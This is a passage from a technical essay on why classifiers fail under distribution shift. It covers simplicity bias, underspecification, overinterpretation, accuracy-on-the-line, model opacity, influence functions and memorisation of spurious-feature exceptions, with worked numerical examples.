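and gradient descent starts with both weights at zero. Both features predict the class well, so at first the weights grow at almost the same rate. As the loss on the matched images falls, the mismatched images hold w₂ back, and it settles near ½ ln(0.95/0.05), or about 1.5. The core weight w₁ keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Reaching a w₁ of 10 takes about 140 times as many steps as reaching 5.

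If training stops at 5, the classifier gets every training image right. But if fog weakens the core signal below about 30% of its usual strength, the background determines the answer, and the classifier gets every mismatched image wrong.

Wilson's account of good generalisation relied on much the same preference for simple solutions. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that this preference can help or harm generalisation, and argues that it can do harm even without an obvious shortcut, when one group of examples is more complex for the model than another.

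It is uncertain how extreme simplicity bias is in ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues designed their datasets to have cleanly separated features, and they hypothesize that real spurious features are simple. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers use such semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias under it, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

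### Underspecification

A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different classifiers with about the same held-out accuracy. One of these may also work on data from somewhere else, but nothing in ordinary training or testing favours it. The lesion example is a different kind of failure, because the rule that works in the new clinic does worse on the original data.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for an average of D days. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 10% a day. But with the first pair, the model predicts that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and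 with the second, about 30%. A forecaster who fits the model to early data may get either answer, depending on the fitting procedure's starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep networks by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the initial parameters. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already learned from 300 million images, varying only the final stage of training on ImageNet. They tested all the copies on ordinary held-out images, badly corrupted versions of those images, and ObjectNet, a collection of images showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

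| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had almost the same accuracy on held-out images, but their accuracy on pixelated images varied over 20 times as much. Held-out accuracy did little to predict which copies would do better on the corrupted images. Pairs of copies also disagreed more often when the images came from a different dataset, on 51% of ObjectNet images compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

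But the seed does not explain most of the fall in accuracy. Average accuracy on pixelated images was 56 points below the held-out average, and a copy two standard deviations above the mean would recover only about 5 of those points. D'Amour and colleagues call their method conservative because changing the seed explores only some of the possible solutions. A network with the same held-out accuracy and much better accuracy on pixelated images might exist, but the experiment doesn't show that one does.

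Language models gave similar results. The researchers trained 100 versions of a system based on the language model BERT to work out whom a pronoun refers to, changing only the random seed. All the versions had between 96.0% and 96.5% accuracy. But on sentences that mention a profession, the correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

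### Overinterpretation

Networks use some patterns that people can't recognise. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 by masking each image one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its original answer, until only 5% of the pixels remained (about 51 of 1,024). One network scored 92.5% on both the full test images and the reduced ones, and was slightly more confident on the reduced ones. Four people classified such reduced images correctly 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

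Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that are meaningless to a person. To check that confidence in the remnants was not peculiar to one network, they trained new networks on only the remnants of the training images. These also scored 92.5% on the remnants of the test images. Networks trained and tested on random selections of 5% of the pixels scored only about 50%. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with about 77.5% for the same type of network using full images.

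These patterns also appeared in the test images and helped to classify them correctly, so they belong to the distribution that both the training and test images came from. Overfitting would instead have reduced accuracy on the test images. The patterns may disappear when someone collects photographs in another way. In the ImageNet examples, the pixels sufficient for "pizza" came mainly from the plate and the table, those for "giant panda" included bamboo, and those for "traffic light" were in the sky.

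The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret. A pattern that people can't recognise isn't necessarily spurious, since a few pixels of fur might be real evidence of a cat. Also, a network that had seen the whole image chose which pixels to keep, so the new networks may have picked up some of its answer from the pixels' positions. The first objection applies less to the ImageNet examples, because bamboo is not part of a panda.

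Overinterpretation is also evidence of underspecification. One network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same architecture reached only 25.8% on them. The two had learned to use different patterns from the same training images.

Text collections can contain similar accidental patterns. In natural-language inference, a classifier must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, and some models did much better than chance without seeing the first. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) reports comparable tests on a widely used collection of fake news, such as giving a model only the metadata. The paper argues that if such a model succeeds, the benchmark needs scrutiny more than the model does.

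### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* found that ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy well for many shifts, even though networks learn many patterns that may not hold elsewhere. The study trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern deep networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. After both axes were rescaled, the points often lay close to a straight line.

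The line fit best for new test sets that closely followed the original collection procedure, explaining over 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. It explained 98% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples generally moved it along the line rather than above it.

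A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each class is a round Gaussian cloud of points, and the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ and moves the clouds in a random direction. For a linear classifier with many input dimensions,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has about 87.5% OOD accuracy, and one with 99% has about 94.8%. The more accurate classifier is better in both places and has a smaller shift gap.

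The tumour dataset is an exception. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals were between about 50% and 95% accurate on images from the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern. The line explained only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images. Wrong labels in the training data can also break the pattern.

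The linear trend is consistent with the experiment on 50 copies of ResNet-50. Those copies had nearly identical in-distribution (ID) accuracy, so even a strong trend across all models would predict almost no difference in their accuracy on the other data. Among models whose ID accuracy differs by tens of percentage points, the differences predicted by the trend can easily be larger than the variation between seeds.

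### What the average can hide

The Gaussian model assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A shift that removes the ink from skin lesions violates that assumption, because it affects the feature that the most accurate classifiers use. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift of this kind. They derive conditions under which a shift can reliably test whether a model relies on spurious correlations, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under those conditions. Finding such a correlation on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

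Some benchmarks deliberately change the spurious feature. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests classifiers that learn new classes of sound from one or five examples per class. Accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the class, and fell further when more of the test sounds had backgrounds that accompanied other classes in the examples. *ODP-Bench* (2025) evaluates methods that estimate a model's out-of-distribution accuracy. These methods failed on datasets with a strong spurious correlation between classes and attributes, but not on subgroups without one.

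Harmful changes can also affect only part of a new dataset. Suppose model A is right on 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of unusual ones, while model B is right on 80% and 60%. If a fifth of the cases at a new hospital are unusual, A is right on 80% overall and B on 76%. A developer who looks only at the average will choose A, even though it is much worse on the unusual cases.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, uses the results of thousands of models to find OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to be less accurate. Some of the subsets it found contained more than half of the OOD data. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that the model that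 was best on average could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the new data, including chest X-rays from a second hospital.

A search for examples that the better models get wrong will usually find some, so a negative correlation within the selected subset is not very surprising. However, Salaudeen and colleagues set aside examples that were simply hard to classify, and they report that the examples within a subset share recognisable content. In the X-ray data, for example, models that improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain all of the subsets, but the results don't show how common such groups are outside these benchmarks. In the preprint, the researchers wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling different examples, but in the published abstract they wrote that it "can be".

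### How far does broad pretraining help?

Many current classifiers are pretrained on a large and varied collection of data before developers fine-tune them on the data for a particular task. In the table above, the pretrained BiT network lost much less accuracy than ResNet-50. Its shift gap on pixelated images was about 31 points, compared with 56 for ResNet-50. On ObjectNet, its accuracy was 34 points below its ImageNet accuracy, compared with 50 for ResNet-50, although this comparison is rougher because ObjectNet covers only 113 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These results are from 2020, and BiT was also a larger network, so pretraining may not account for all of the difference.

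The benefit of pretraining depends on the task. *Accuracy on the Line* found that pretraining on ImageNet raised both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on satellite images, but the pretrained models fell on the same line relating ID to OOD accuracy as models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied camera angles helped with new camera locations, whereas satellite images are all taken from overhead.

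Fine-tuning may undo part of the benefit. When ImageNet models classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10, their accuracy differed less between the original and newly collected test sets than that of ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Nothing in the ImageNet models' training favoured the original set, so training on CIFAR-10 probably causes part of the usual drop. Their accuracy was still lower on the new set, which suggests that its images are also somewhat harder for current methods, though people do about equally well on both sets.

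Some shifts remain difficult in recent tests. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50 with standard training on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. Accuracy on a location left out of training averaged 49.0% and ranged from 40.8% to 55.4%. On OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in four visual styles, accuracy on an unseen style averaged 67.1%, with 51.9% for clip art and 77.8% for ordinary photographs. These figures also reflect how hard each location or style is to classify without any shift, so they do not measure the drop in accuracy caused by the shift. ResNet-50 is also an old architecture, and larger pretrained models may do considerably better.

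The shift gap of those larger models is hard to measure because their training data cover so much. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale collections may already include the domains that researchers use as OOD tests. A model that has seen millions of sketches may classify new sketches well, but sketches are not OOD for that model. Its accuracy is still useful to someone who needs to classify sketches. It gives much less reason to expect high accuracy on images from a new scanner or factory camera whose pictures are unlike anything on the web.

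Similar doubts apply to language models. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) question whether results on out-of-distribution datasets reflect the failures that occur in use, and compare those results with known failure modes of question-answering models. Pathak and colleagues list prompt structure and word frequency among the shortcuts that large language models use. More varied training data can weaken a spurious correlation by including cases that break it. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen objects to the common assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

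## What makes a deep network opaque, and do readable models hold up better?

Deep networks are hard to read mainly because they are large, and the influence of their training data is hard to trace because they learn from a long sequence of small batches. Someone who could read a network might notice, before it is used on new data, that it relies on ink or backgrounds. There is much less evidence that opacity makes classifiers fragile. Readable models can also depend on shortcuts, and the few relevant studies of distribution shift did not directly compare readable classifiers with deep networks.

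### Five suspected causes

Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen distinguishes inference-opacity, which concerns the step from input to output, from training-opacity, which concerns the step from training data to parameters. He illustrates the difference with a doctor, who can defend a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by recalling past patients with the same symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

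Søgaard considers five common properties of deep networks that people have blamed for their opacity. To test each property, Søgaard adds it to a small model that people already understand and asks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a deep network would be a poor test, because the network may be opaque for several reasons and could stay opaque without that property.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
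|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a very large number of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values can vary by any amount instead of being yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The output is not just a weighted sum of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal parameters have no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training uses small batches in sequence | No | Yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

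The small models are decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree asks a series of if-then questions. A tree might put red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. No weighted sum of colour and shape can separate these classes, so the tree is nonlinear, but it is easy to follow. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities. Its parameters are continuous, but a small one is easy to understand.

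Instrumentality seems a stronger candidate, since nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of a network should stand for. Søgaard compares such a unit to a compound quantity like mass, which is volume times density. A small decision tree that splits on mass is no harder to read than one that splits on volume. A real unit may combine thousands of inputs, or respond to several unrelated features at once (superposition), but Søgaard would attribute the difficulty to the number of things combined, which is again a matter of size.

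Size makes a model opaque. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can see why a classifier calls it positive. But nobody can keep track of thousands of words that each contribute a little to the classification of a long review. A decision tree with a million leaves is also opaque under Søgaard's definition, which concerns why a model gives its outputs in general. People can follow each decision, because classifying one input may take only about 20 questions, but the answers reveal very little about the rest of the tree.

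Søgaard conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque, but has no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity. If the conjecture is right, making a network somewhat smaller will not help much. Removing 95% of the parameters from a network with a million still leaves 50,000. A much smaller model that imitates the network may be readable, but the smaller it is, the less faithful the imitation can be.

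### Why the order of training matters

A large naive Bayes classifier is hard to understand as a whole, but anyone can recompute any of its parameters by counting training examples. Counting does not work for a network that learns in small steps, even if the network is tiny.

A perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, can compute the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from inputs x₁ and x₂ and answer "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" if it is below. Both weights start at zero. When the perceptron gets an example wrong (a score of zero counts as wrong), training adds the example's inputs to the weights if the right answer was positive and subtracts them if it was negative. Suppose the two training examples are A, a positive example with inputs (1, 3), and B, a negative example with inputs (−3, −1).

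If A comes first, the weights become (1, 3). The perceptron then gets B right, so nothing more changes. If B comes first, the weights become (3, 1), and the perceptron then gets A right. Both versions fit both examples, but they classify a new input of (1, −1) differently. It scores −2 with the weights (1, 3) and 2 with (3, 1).

The perceptron has only two weights, which anyone can read, so it is not inference-opaque. But when it is trained on thousands of examples over many passes, nobody could look at the data and say why the weights ended up where they did. Inference-opacity also does not depend on training history. Random initialisation could in principle produce the exact parameters of a trained network, and the result would be just as hard to read.

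Some methods that learn from one example at a time avoid this problem. ID5R, which builds decision trees, guarantees the same tree whatever order the examples arrive in. Developers of deep networks can record the order of the batches and the random seed, but replaying that record only reproduces the network without explaining it. Søgaard estimates that summarising the training history of a network with n parameters and m batches means summarising at least m × n² interactions, or 10¹⁸ if n and m are both a million.

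*The Opacity of Descent* makes the related claim that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution training will find and can only understand it afterwards. This is probably too strong in general, since Shah and colleagues proved which feature training would favour in one simple case.

### Is deep learning opaque in its own way?

The philosopher Florian Boge argues that deep learning is opaque in a way that other scientific models are not. Boge distinguishes how a network changes in response to data from what it has learned about the data. Not knowing how a network learns is a familiar kind of opacity, since computer simulations can also be too complicated to follow. But scientists who write a simulation start with a description of what they want to simulate, while developers of a deep network start with data and may not know which patterns in it make the network's predictions succeed.

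Boge's main examples come from particle physics. In one benchmark, physicists trained classifiers to recognise signs of new particles in simulated collisions. Shallow networks and boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, did much better when the physicists supplied calculated quantities such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. Deep networks improved only slightly with these quantities, apparently because they had already learned much of the same information from the raw measurements.

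In another study, physicists removed the information about one quantity at a time from the data and measured how the network's performance changed. For one type of hypothetical particle, removing the information about mass left the network unable to recognise it. For another type, the network did no better than chance only after they also removed a quantity related to the particles' directions. They learned what information the network had used without studying its parameters or its training, which is why Boge treats the two kinds of opacity as independent.

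Søgaard replies that people also find other learning methods, such as large combinations of different models, inference-opaque. So if Boge's what-opacity is unique to deep networks, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity. Søgaard concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them.

Boge and Søgaard disagree partly about what to compare deep networks with. Boge mostly contrasts them with simulations and traditional scientific models, while Søgaard contrasts them with other methods that learn from data. A very large collection of decision trees is surely opaque, as Søgaard says, and people are also unsure which patterns it has found. But Boge's distinction is useful whether or not it applies only to deep learning. To predict how a lesion classifier will do in a new clinic, a developer needs to know whether it uses ink or shape, but not how each parameter got its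 value.

### Large models need not overfit

Size alone does not produce overfitting, so even if size causes inference-opacity, the most opaque networks need not overfit the most. In the double-descent calculation, cutting a linear model from 1,000 features to 110, just above its 100 training examples, would make it easier to read but greatly increase the error due to noise. A polynomial short enough to fit on one line can also overfit badly.

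The bound that Wilson uses provides a weaker connection, because it gives a better guarantee to a classifier with a shorter description, and very short descriptions are probably easier to read. But the guarantee covers only new data from the training distribution, and a compressed file can be short without being readable.

### Tracing a decision to its training examples

If training-opacity is ignorance of how the data shaped a network, one remedy is to look for the training examples behind a particular decision. The most direct method is to leave out one example, train again and see how the loss on the test input changes. With 50,000 training examples, this would take 50,000 more training runs, so researchers usually estimate the effect. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give the standard estimate, called an influence function:

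influence of training example i on test example j = −∇L(j)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on an example, which describes how that loss changes with each parameter. H contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that giving example i more weight should lower the loss on example j.

These estimates can change a great deal when developers train the same kind of network again. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), Karthikeyan and Søgaard scored every training example's influence on 200 test examples, then varied the starting parameters, the order of the data or the batch size. All the methods, including leaving out an example and retraining, were extremely sensitive to the starting parameters. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) cites the figures for influence functions. Between runs, the lists of the most influential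 tenth of examples overlapped by at most about 33%, and the rank correlation was below 0.07, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship.

The perceptron shows how this can happen. When A comes first, leaving out B changes nothing, but leaving out A changes the weights to (3, 1) and reverses the answer for (1, −1). When B comes first, it determines the answer, and leaving out A changes nothing. The effect of an example in a deep network also depends on what the network has already learned, which depends on its starting parameters and the earlier examples.

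An unstable attribution can still be correct. The experiments on underspecification and overinterpretation found that networks trained from different seeds can use different patterns, so two networks may give the same answer because of different training examples. But an attribution that is correct for one network may be of little use to a developer who wants to remove some examples and retrain. *f-INE* (2025) therefore measures influence statistically, by testing whether the distribution of scores across random training runs changes when an example is left out.

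Some of the instability comes from the measurement itself. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested attribution on models trained by reinforcement learning, a different task from classification. One score beat chance (0.5) on one batch of a model's outputs, reaching 0.624. On a fresh batch from the same model, it fell to 0.526, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

Training examples also interact in their effects on a model. If a training set contains two copies of a rare photograph, leaving out either one may change nothing, while leaving out both changes the model's answer. A method that scores examples one at a time can therefore miss the importance of both. *Under the Influence* (2026) deliberately studied behaviour in small language models that seemed likely to depend on specific training examples, and still found that these interactions played a considerable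 role.

Estimates of training data's influence are steadier when the data is considered in broad groups. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the contributions of whole domains of text were broadly consistent across starting parameters and data orders, apart from one run in which learning failed. In *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tables of data, grouping training tasks by the process that generated them raised the stability of influence scores modestly, from 0.85 to 0.91. The paper also warns that two methods can each give stable results while disagreeing with each other.

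Some finer-grained attributions are also stable. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports highly consistent rankings across seeds when it traces one mechanism in a language model instead of a single output. *Make Every Example Count* found that self-influence, the effect of a training example on the loss for that same example, was much more stable than the influence of one example on another. Self-influence can help find outliers and wrong labels, but it does not explain a model's answer to a new input.

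Tracing can also reveal a shortcut that is absent from the test image. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the important regions of a test image, mostly highlighted the sheep and could not highlight the missing square.

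Their own method finds training images whose loss gradients point in a similar direction to the test image's, then identifies the pixels in those images that most affect the similarity. The most influential images were of sheep with the red square, and the method highlighted the square. Many training images contained the square, so it probably mattered little which of them the method picked, and the result may be less sensitive to the seed than a claim about one particular image.

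Bacha and George also checked the highlighted pixels on CIFAR-10 by training a network for one more step on a partly masked image. On average, the loss on the related test image fell by 0.078 when they kept the top 20% of pixels and rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. This supports the method's explanation of a given network, but does not test whether a retrained network would have learned from the same pixels.

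### Do readable models hold up better under shift?

A readable model can depend on its training distribution as much as any deep network. In the invented lesion example, the best classifier for the training distribution adds 2.9 to a lesion's score if there is ink and subtracts 2.9 if there isn't, adds or subtracts 1.7 depending on the lesion's shape, and diagnoses cancer if the total is above zero. Anyone can see that ink outweighs shape. But in a clinic where nobody marks lesions with ink, the model misses every cancer unless someone notices the problem and removes the ink term.

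Insisting on a readable model may still help indirectly, by changing which patterns the model can learn. Generalised additive models, for example, predict with a sum of one curve per feature. GA²Ms add a surface for each pair of features:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ⱼ₎ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

People can plot each curve and surface to see what it contributes. A model with ten features has up to 45 surfaces, which a patient reader could study. A model with 50 features has up to 1,225, which makes the model as a whole opaque, by Søgaard's argument.

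This structure might help with unfamiliar combinations of features. Suppose a training set has no patient who is old, heavy and a smoker, but has patients with each pair of these traits. The training set then provides evidence for each of a GA²M's curves and surfaces. The model's prediction for a patient with all three traits will be good if the traits have no further joint effect.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested this idea with a new GA²M. On ordinary held-out data from 300 tabular datasets, it ranked 11th among about 30 models for predicting numbers and 7th for each of two kinds of classification. The other models included deep networks, so the additive structure did not reduce accuracy much on such data.

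To test the models under shift, the researchers used only datasets with numerical inputs and a number to predict. They cut a connected region out of each dataset, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. A search procedure moved the region to make prediction as hard as possible for a simpler model. They compared the GA²M with LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, using R². A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average, and negative scores have no lower limit.

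The GA²M's score fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets in the final comparison. Its average advantage was 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. Two datasets account for more than half of the total advantage. Without them, the average is about 0.10, and the median over all 22 datasets is about 0.12. The largest advantage, 2.117, comes from predicting laptop prices. Both models' raw scores on the shifted laptop data are below zero in the study's table, so the researchers' own rules should have excluded that dataset.

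The researchers excluded datasets where both models scored below zero, on the grounds that neither had learned anything useful about the missing region. On two of these, both computer-activity datasets, the GA²M scored about −111 and −232, while LightGBM scored about −5.7 and −5.5, although both models had scored around 0.98 on ordinary test data. Boosted trees usually keep their predictions close to the range of the training labels, while smooth curves can go far outside it. A small typical drop in score may therefore come with a risk of occasional enormous errors.

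The comparison is some evidence that additive structure helps under this kind of covariate shift, but it is little evidence about opacity. LightGBM is not a deep network, and the GA²M differs from it in smoothness as well as readability. The researchers also left out shifts that break a spurious correlation, which are the ones that make shortcuts fail.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared deep networks with boosted trees under distribution shift. TableShift has 15 binary classification tasks, including predicting diabetes across racial groups and income across regions. Gardner and colleagues found that none of the 19 methods they tested consistently outperformed boosted trees, on either in-distribution or out-of-distribution data. Dimitriadis and colleagues discuss TableShift but built their own test from other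 datasets.

For the best tuned boosted-tree model, the shift gap ranged across tasks from 1.25 points for predicting income in a new region to 34.49 points for predicting students' answers at new schools. Gardner and colleagues chose only tasks where strong models had a gap, so these figures don't measure how often shift does harm. Across all tasks and models, in-distribution accuracy and the change in how common each class was together explained 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy.

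That leaves little variation for the type of model to explain, but the large differences between tasks make the 99% less informative than it sounds. If OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of the remaining 1% of the variance would still be 1.5 points, which could matter when choosing between two models for one task. TableShift also included no additive model or other model designed to be readable, so it can't show whether readable models hold up better. It shows only that the deep networks it tested had no consistent advantage over boosted trees.

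Additive models are harder to apply to images, because a single pixel means very little. In a concept-based network, a deep network first detects concepts that people have named, such as fluid around a lung, and a simpler model then predicts the disease from those concepts. Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, built such a system from an ordinary network trained on 220,763 chest X-rays. It uses several simple models, each for a different subset of the images.

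They measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. For fluid around the lungs, the original network scored 0.92, and concept-based networks trained from scratch scored between 0.78 and 0.83. The new system scored 0.93 on the 90% of images that its simple models covered, and 0.91 on all the images when an opaque network handled the rest.

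The researchers then adapted the concept-based system and the original network to X-rays from a second hospital, using between 2.5% and 15% of that hospital's training data. The concept-based system did about 5% better on two diseases. Because both models trained on the new hospital's data, this result doesn't show how well either would have done there unchanged. The researchers also transferred only the simple models that had handled the easier images, so the comparison may overstate the concept-based system's advantage.

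Ghosh and colleagues assume that the concepts carry over between hospitals, and warn that the concepts may not be causal. They did not test the system for shortcuts, but one could easily arise if the network that detects fluid responded to a tube that doctors use to drain it. The rule "fluid means disease" would still look sensible to a doctor, because the shortcut would be in the detector that the rule relies on. Adapting the system to a new hospital might not remove the shortcut, because Ghosh and colleagues got their initial concept labels there by running the original detector on the new images.

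## Does overfitting make a classifier more dependent on its training distribution?

Overfitting can make a classifier more dependent on its training distribution, but in the known cases the data also contains spurious or irrelevant features that the classifier can use. In the clearest case, a network learns a shortcut that fits most training examples and memorises the exceptions. Its training error reaches zero without it learning the core feature, so it fails on data where examples like the exceptions are common. Experiments on image classifiers broadly fit this account, but much of the theory covers only linear models.

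### Memorising the exceptions

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and 90% of the cows in its training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A rule based on the background gets the other 10% wrong. Training can correct these errors by making the classifier rely more on the animal, which also helps with new images. It can also make the classifier memorize accidental details of each exceptional photograph, which doesn't help with new images.

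Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, study this choice in a model where each input has three parts. The core feature is the class y, which is +1 or −1, plus some random variation. The spurious feature is γa plus some random variation, where a matches y with probability ρ in the training data but only half the time in the test data. The third part is d coordinates of random noise that differs between examples. A large γ makes the spurious feature bigger than the core feature, so gradient descent learns the spurious one faster.

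Their theorem covers a linear classifier trained with ERM and a vanishing penalty on large weights, as the number of training examples grows without limit. The classifier gets every training example right. If the noise coordinates are negligible, it relies only on the core feature and also gets new examples right. Otherwise, its answers on new examples follow the spurious feature, so it gets every new exception wrong.

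The theorem assumes that d is much larger than log n, which makes the noise in different examples nearly perpendicular. The classifier can then memorise one example with almost no effect on its predictions for others. The theorem also assumes that γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and m is the number of training examples that fit the shortcut. Under these conditions, a background that matches the class in just over 50.1% of the training examples is enough to cause the failure.

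### A worked example

A finite example shows why training might favour memorisation. Suppose each of 100 training examples has a core feature equal to y, a spurious feature equal to 5a and 10,000 noise coordinates with a standard deviation of 0.1. Many sets of weights give every training example a score of exactly y. Suppose also that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as in the earlier curve-fitting example.

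Let c be the core feature's contribution to the score for the correct class, and s the background's contribution when it matches. The noise has to supply the rest of each training score, which is 1 − c − s for a typical example and 1 − c + s for an exception. The noise in each example has a squared length of about 100, so supplying an amount r adds about r²/100 to the sum of squared weights. With 10 exceptions, training therefore minimises

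c² + s²/25 + 0.9(1 − c − s)² + 0.1(1 − c + s)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2c + 0.8s = 1 and 0.8c + 1.04s = 0.8, so c is about 0.28 and s about 0.56.

| Example | Core | Background | Noise | Score for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, in training | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Exception, in training | 0.28 | −0.56 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Typical, new | 0.28 | 0.56 | about 0 | 0.83 |
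| Exception, new | 0.28 | −0.56 | about 0 | −0.28 |

The noise adds or subtracts only about 0.04 from the score of a new example, so the classifier misclassifies nearly every new exception. Its error is zero on the training data, 10% on new in-distribution data and 50% on data where the background matches only half the time. The generalisation gap is therefore 10 points and the shift gap is 40 points.

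A rule that used only the background would have the same error on both kinds of new data, but it would also get 10% of the training examples wrong. Memorising those examples eliminates the training error, and with it the reason to learn the core feature. Without the noise coordinates, an exact fit requires c + s = 1 for typical examples and c − s = 1 for exceptions. The only solution is c = 1 and s = 0, so a single exception in the training set makes the classifier ignore the background.

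The classifier memorises because that keeps its weights small. Using the core feature alone, with no memorisation, requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The background gives the same score with a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the sum, and correcting each exception by memorising it adds another 0.04. With 10 exceptions the total is 0.44, and the best mixture of features lowers it to 0.28.

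With 30 exceptions, relying on the background and memorising them all would give an objective value of 1.24. The best solution now has a core contribution of 0.46 and a background contribution of 0.21, so a new exception scores 0.25 and the classifier gets it right. The classifier begins to get new exceptions right between 18 and 19 exceptions. The theorem does not cover the case with 30 exceptions, since in the theorem's limit a classifier would fail even with that many.

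More data can also prevent the failure. With 1,000 examples, 100 of them exceptions, and the same 10,000 noise coordinates, the core contribution rises to about 0.8 and the background contribution falls below 0.2. There are now ten times as many exceptions to memorise, but using the core feature is no harder than before.

None of this depends on opacity. The failing classifier gives the core feature a weight of 0.28 and a background signal a weight of 0.11, but the background signal is five times as large, so it outweighs the core feature. Anyone who reads these two weights can work out that the classifier will get new exceptions wrong. The 10,000 noise weights are too many to take in, but they hardly affect new examples.

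### Do larger models rely more on shortcuts?

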